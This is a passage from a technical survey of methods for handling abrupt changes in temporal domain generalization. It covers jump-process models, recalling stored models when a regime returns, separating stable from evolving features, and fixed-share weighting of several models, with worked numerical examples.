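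$$-\sum_j \log\lambda(z(\tau_j)) - \sum_j \log p(k_j \mid z(\tau_j)) + \int \lambda(z(t))\,dt$$

The first two terms favour a high rate at the times of events and a high probability for their features. The integral penalises a high rate at all other times. If the rate is constant, the minimising rate is the number of events divided by the length of the record.

Suppose the crescents jumped forwards four times in 40 time units, by 80, 90, 90 and 100 degrees. The estimated rate is 0.1 jumps per unit, which gives a 63% chance of at least one jump in the next ten units. With only four events, however, a 95% confidence interval for the average gap between jumps runs from about 4 to 37 units. A normal distribution fitted to the jump sizes has a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of 7. A jump of 90 degrees backwards lies 25 standard deviations from that mean, so its probability under the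 model is practically zero.

If two of the four jumps had gone forwards and two backwards, the model could have learned their rate and typical size, but not which direction was more likely for the next. The learned distribution does not include the direction of an unprecedented jump, such as a sudden reversal of all labels.

Even knowing the correct distribution of jumps does not always improve a single forecast. If each step has a 10% chance of an extra 90 degrees, adding the average of 9 degrees to every forecast lowers the mean squared error from 810 to 729 but raises the mean absolute error from 9 to 16.2 degrees, because the forecast is now wrong at ordinary steps too.

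Jia and Benson had far more events to learn from than a TDG method would have. In one simulation, the 300 training sequences contained about 30,000 events. Across four kinds of simulated process, the model's estimated event rate was off by 1.3% to 17.1%, compared with 3.2% to 24.3% for a recurrent network. On real data, it predicted the wrong type for the next Stack Overflow badge 52.7% of the time, slightly less often than the best competitor (53.7%). It did worse than the best competitor at predicting the reasons for patients' clinical visits, with an error of 19.8% compared with 16.8%.

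These experiments show that the model can learn from recorded events. Past domains in TDG do not come with a list of jumps, and Jia and Benson did not use the model to predict a classifier's weights, so using it this way is only a possibility. Despite its similar title, *Neural Jump Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) describes a model whose state jumps whenever a new observation arrives, whether or not the data have changed abruptly.

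### Recalling a model when a regime returns

If an old regime returns, reusing a stored model can save the time needed to relearn it, but the system must first recognise the regime. *Fingerprinting Concepts in Data Streams with Supervised and Unsupervised Meta-Information* (2026) describes the general approach of storing a representation of each regime and comparing it with new data.

In *Continuous Evolution Pool*, Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025) recognise regimes from the inputs alone. They keep a pool of time-series forecasters and store the mean and spread of each one's inputs. The forecaster whose stored values are closest to those of the new inputs makes the next prediction. If the mean of the new inputs is more than three standard deviations from that forecaster's stored mean, the system copies the forecaster and trains the copy on the new regime.

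Using the pool with seven types of forecaster on eight datasets reduced squared error in 47 of the 56 combinations. The average reduction across all 56 was 3.5%, and the largest was 23.9%, on exchange rates. The pool made no difference on road traffic, and hardly any in a separate test of one-step forecasts, in which the inputs changed only gradually. The system deletes a forecaster once its idle time exceeds 1.5 times the number of predictions it has made. A forecaster that has made 100 predictions is therefore deleted after more than 150 time points without use, so forecasters for rare regimes are deleted first.

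#### Recognising regimes from their labels

Inputs cannot identify a regime if only the label rule changes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Recall or Relearn?*, use labels instead, which arrive one batch of 100 examples late. Their system, MICE, uses TabPFN, a network trained in advance to make predictions from any table of labelled examples without changing its own weights. To store a model, MICE only has to store up to 1,000 examples. It works in four steps:

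1. A change test looks for a rise in the error rate. When it finds one, MICE closes the current segment of data.
2. If an existing set of stored examples predicts the segment almost as well as the segment's own examples do, MICE merges the two. Otherwise it starts a new set. It keeps at most 12 sets.
3. MICE makes predictions from each stored set and from several windows of recent data, and weights them in proportion to $e^{-10\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average log loss on the latest labelled batch.
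4. It mixes the result with the prediction from the latest 1,000 examples, according to how well each has done over roughly the last ten batches.

The third step reacts quickly when the losses differ clearly. A lead of 0.5 gives a stored set 148 times as much weight as its rival, but a lead of 0.01 gives it only 1.1 times as much. On real data, the median lead was about 0.01, so chance could easily change the weights. The fourth step limits the harm this can do. Wu and colleagues prove that the recent loss of MICE never exceeds that of the latest 1,000 examples by more than 1.39. Recent loss here is half the squared error of the predicted probabilities, at most 1 per batch, summed with declining weights that add up to 10. The guarantee is loose, but the largest excess in their check on 33 streams was 0.15.

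The main comparison used 24 artificial streams and 29 real ones. In the artificial streams, three label rules took turns without any change in the inputs. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

| Method | Artificial streams | Real streams |
|---|---|---|
| MICE | 86.4 | 83.8 |
| Discarding old data after a detected change | 84.1 | 81.5 |
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| Latest 1,000 examples | 61.9 | 83.3 |

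MICE beat discarding the old data on 70 of another 72 artificial streams, whose regimes changed at random points. Its average lead was 5.2 points when regimes lasted 500 examples and 1.5 points when they lasted 2,000. Recall lets the network skip relearning, which takes up a smaller part of a long regime. It also helps little when the network can relearn the rule quickly. The simplest rules in the study could be relearned from 50 examples, while the hardest needed more than 1,000. Recall cannot prevent errors in the first batch after a jump, because the labels that identify the regime have not arrived.

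The table also includes an extrapolating model, the version of TabPFN described in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024). It was trained on artificial datasets whose causal structure changes gradually, so that it can extend such changes into the future. On the artificial streams, it was 7.7 points less accurate than simply discarding old data after a detected change. Direct comparisons between extrapolating models and methods designed for jumps are rare, but every method in this one kept receiving labels, so it did not test TDG.

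On the real streams, MICE was only half a point better than using the latest 1,000 examples. A window of 3,000 examples was more accurate than a fixed-segment version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams, and took less than half the time. The fixed-segment version still had slightly higher average accuracy because it did much better on five streams with strong drift.

### Separating stable features from evolving ones

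A system can separate the parts of the data that change from those that do not, instead of switching between whole models. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this with their method, MISTS, in *Enhancing Evolving Domain Generalization through Dynamic Latent Representations*. In their theoretical model, a label $y$ of 1 or −1 produces an invariant feature $z_c$, whose average is $y\mu_c$, and an evolving feature $z_t$, whose average is $y\mu_t$. They prove that for any period, some classifier using both features has a lower error than the best classifier using only $z_c$.

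A method still has to find that classifier without future data. Suppose each feature is a single number with a standard deviation of 1, and $\mu_c=\mu_t=1$. The best classifier based on $z_c$ has an error of 15.9%, and using the sum of the two features lowers it to 7.9%. If $\mu_t$ then jumps to −1, the features cancel on average and the error of the sum rises to 50%. Including the evolving feature therefore lowers the expected error only if the probability of such a reversal is below 19%.

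MISTS is an autoencoder with one code for invariant features and one for evolving features. It resembles LSSAE, but its classifier uses both codes, and it doesn't constrain the evolving code to change slowly. Instead, it penalises the mutual information between the two codes, which measures how strongly they depend on each other. Recurrent networks predict how the evolving code and the classifier change over time.

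MISTS averaged 69.9% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 67.0% for LSSAE and 62.3% for the pooled model. Most of the useful information came from the invariant code. Removing the evolving code lowered accuracy on rotated digits from 47.5% to 45.7%, while removing the invariant code lowered it to 10.2%, about the level of chance for ten digits.

Xie, Chen and colleagues also tested MISTS on the dataset with reversed labels on which LSSAE had failed. Seven of its 12 training periods already follow the new rule. MISTS reached 70.1%, down from 78.2% without the reversal. DRAIN reached 71.0%, LSSAE 63.6% and the pooled model 62.3%. The researchers acknowledge that all the methods they compared visually have room to improve on abrupt changes. They say a method should adjust the relative importance of the two codes automatically, but leave this to future work.

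#### Normalising first in time-series forecasting

Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, separate two kinds of change. Their "temporal shift" is a change in the level or spread of a series. They reserve "concept drift" for a change in how the series depends on other variables. Their method, ShifTS, deals with temporal shift first:

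1. It rescales the recent past of each series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It forecasts a summary of the other variables, made up of the patterns that related most consistently to the target during training. These patterns may come from the past or from the forecast period itself.
3. It uses the summary to correct an ordinary forecast of the target.
4. It reverses the rescaling.

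After a lasting jump in level, rescaling works well once all the recent data come from the new level. Until then, it accounts for only part of the jump. For example, if a series jumps from 100 to 190 and a quarter of the recent data come from after the jump, the recent mean is 122.5, well below the new level. If the jump comes during the forecast period, rescaling returns the forecasts to the old level and misses the jump.

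The table shows the average squared error of a forecasting model called Crossformer, without changes, with rescaling alone and with all of ShifTS:

| Dataset | Unchanged | Rescaling alone | ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu-like illness | 3.705 | 0.815 | 0.668 |
| Exchange rates | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Transformer temperature, first set | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| Transformer temperature, second set | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

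Rescaling accounts for 95% to 99% of the improvement. With iTransformer, a newer model that already rescales its inputs, ShifTS lowered the error by 5% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues did not test ShifTS on deliberately introduced jumps. Wu and colleagues included a version adapted to classification, which reached only 51.1% on their artificial streams. That is a weak test of ShifTS, because the method was designed to forecast numerical series, and rescaling inputs cannot help if only the rule for labelling them changes.

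### Weighting several models as labels arrive

If labels arrive after each prediction, a system can run a forecasting method, the latest model and a pooled model side by side and shift weight to whichever works best. Herbster and Warmuth introduced the fixed-share algorithm for this purpose in 1998. Suppose there are $N$ models with weights $w_i$ that add up to one, and model $i$ gives the true label a probability of $p_i$. The combined prediction is the weighted average of the models' probabilities. After each label, the algorithm updates the weights in two steps:

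$$v_i = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}, \qquad w_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\,(1-v_i)$$

The first step applies Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to models that assigned the true label a high probability. In the second step, each model passes a share $\alpha$ of its weight to the others. This stops any weight from falling below a minimum, so a model that predicted poorly for a long time can regain weight quickly.

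#### The cost of not knowing when to switch

Under log loss, a prediction that gives the true label probability $p$ has a loss of $-\ln p$ nats. The algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of a reference, here the best sequence of models with $m$ switches, chosen with hindsight.

Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, describe fixed share as a hidden Markov model in which the hidden state is the model to follow. The algorithm predicts like a Bayesian average over all possible sequences of models. Over $T$ rounds, a sequence with $m$ switches has the prior probability

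$$\frac1N\left(\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\right)^m(1-\alpha)^{T-1-m}$$

The average gives the observed labels at least this fraction of the probability that the sequence gives them, so the regret is at most minus the logarithm of the fraction. With the best choice, $\alpha=m/(T-1)$, this equals

$$\ln N + m\ln(N-1) + (T-1)\,H\!\left(\frac{m}{T-1}\right), \qquad H(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

For three models, 100 rounds and two switches, the terms are 1.10, 1.39 and 9.78, so the extra loss is at most about 12.3 nats. The largest term comes from not knowing when the switches happen. The bound is 0.12 nats per round, so fixed share assigns the true labels, on a geometric average, at least 88% of the probability that the best sequence assigns them. Over 1,000 rounds with two switches, the bound rises only to 16.9 nats.

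The number of switches is not known in advance, but $\alpha$ need not be exact. With $\alpha=0.01$ instead of 0.0202, the limit for 100 rounds is 12.7 nats, and with $\alpha=0.1$ it is 17.3. The guarantee holds for any data, including data that change abruptly. But it is relative to the best sequence of the available models, and if all three models fail after a jump, that sequence fails too.

#### The weights through one jump

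Suppose that before a jump, the forecaster gives each true label a probability of 0.9, the latest model 0.8 and the pooled model 0.6. After the jump, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and none of the models relearns. With $\alpha=0.02$ and a long stable period beforehand, the weights used for the first six predictions after the jump are:

| Prediction | Forecaster | Latest model | Pooled model | Combined probability of the true label |
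|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 8.3% | 2.9% | 0.22 |
| 2 | 79.3% | 11.9% | 8.8% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 63.3% | 15.1% | 21.6% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 41.7% | 15.5% | 42.7% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 22.0% | 12.7% | 65.4% | 0.47 |
| 6 | 10.0% | 8.8% | 81.2% | 0.53 |

The pooled model overtakes the forecaster after three labels. Over the six predictions, the combination loses 6.4 nats, compared with 9.7 for the forecaster alone and 3.1 for the pooled model alone.

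The small exchange of weight makes this possible. Without it ($\alpha=0$), and with equal starting weights, the forecaster would have $(0.9/0.6)^{100}$ times the pooled model's weight after 100 stable rounds. Each label after the jump reduces this ratio by a factor of three, so the pooled model would need 37 labels to catch up.

Fixed share works without detecting whether a jump has happened, though it can also serve as the basis of a detector, as in *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024). But it needs labels to update its weights, so in TDG the weights would stay at their last values before deployment. The forecaster in this example would keep its 88.8% weight however badly it performed.

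### How close existing systems come

As of December 2026, no published TDG system appears to combine extrapolating a path of model weights with detecting changes and a reported test on jumps. The closest is NOMADD, which chooses between a forecast and a fallback before deployment.

Shah and Burghardt (2026), in *NOMADD*, train a pooled model and a separate model for each past period. For neural networks and logistic regression, the method records how far each period's weights lie from the pooled model's, finds the main directions of movement and fits a straight line along each. If the line has a level $\ell$ at the last period and a slope $s$, the forecast $h$ periods ahead is

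$$\ell + \frac{s}{1+\lambda}\left(\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h\right)$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks the slope and $\phi$ makes each further step smaller than the last. NOMADD then moves the pooled model all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the way to the forecast. To choose the settings, it tests how well they would have predicted each of the last three training periods from earlier ones.

Damping limits the harm from a jump just before deployment. With $\phi=0.7$ and $\lambda=0$, the forecast can never move more than about 2.3 times the slope beyond the level, whereas an undamped forecast keeps moving indefinitely. But damping also makes the forecast lag behind a real trend, so that after five periods it has moved 1.9 steps instead of five.

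NOMADD helped greatly on two artificial datasets with regular change. On the rotating crescents, the AUC of logistic regression rose from 0.41 to 0.78. On 15 real datasets, the average change for each of the five model types was between −0.011 and +0.011, and only XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, improved significantly. The option to keep the pooled model did not always prevent losses. On house sales in Ames, Iowa, for example, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.839 to 0.814. Shah and Burghardt state that methods that extrapolate a trend cannot anticipate abrupt changes.

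*Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a forecaster for mobile network traffic that updates gently until a test of its losses detects drift, then updates aggressively. It adapts as data arrive but does not extrapolate the path of its weights. AURA predicts how its weights will move, and Gerson and colleagues tested it on jumps, but they have only suggested adding a change detector.

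Another untested suggestion, from *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*, is to learn the pattern of change only from a recent window. LSSAE learns it from the first period onwards, which the paper gives as a possible reason for the model's failure on the reversed labels. Combined with a change detector, a version that uses a recent window could start a new path after each jump.

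The new path would be unreliable at first. If a quantity follows a straight line and each observation has an independent error of variance $s^2$, the error variance of a one-step forecast from a line fitted to the latest $r$ observations is

$$\frac{4r+2}{r(r-1)}\,s^2$$

The error variance of extrapolation falls from the $5s^2$ found earlier for two observations to $1.1s^2$ with five and $0.47s^2$ with ten. Using the latest value gives an error variance of $s^2$, but misses the trend. Unless the trend is strong compared with the noise, a combined system should therefore use the latest model for the first few periods after a jump, then return to extrapolation. With yearly domains and a weak trend, the wait would be about five years.
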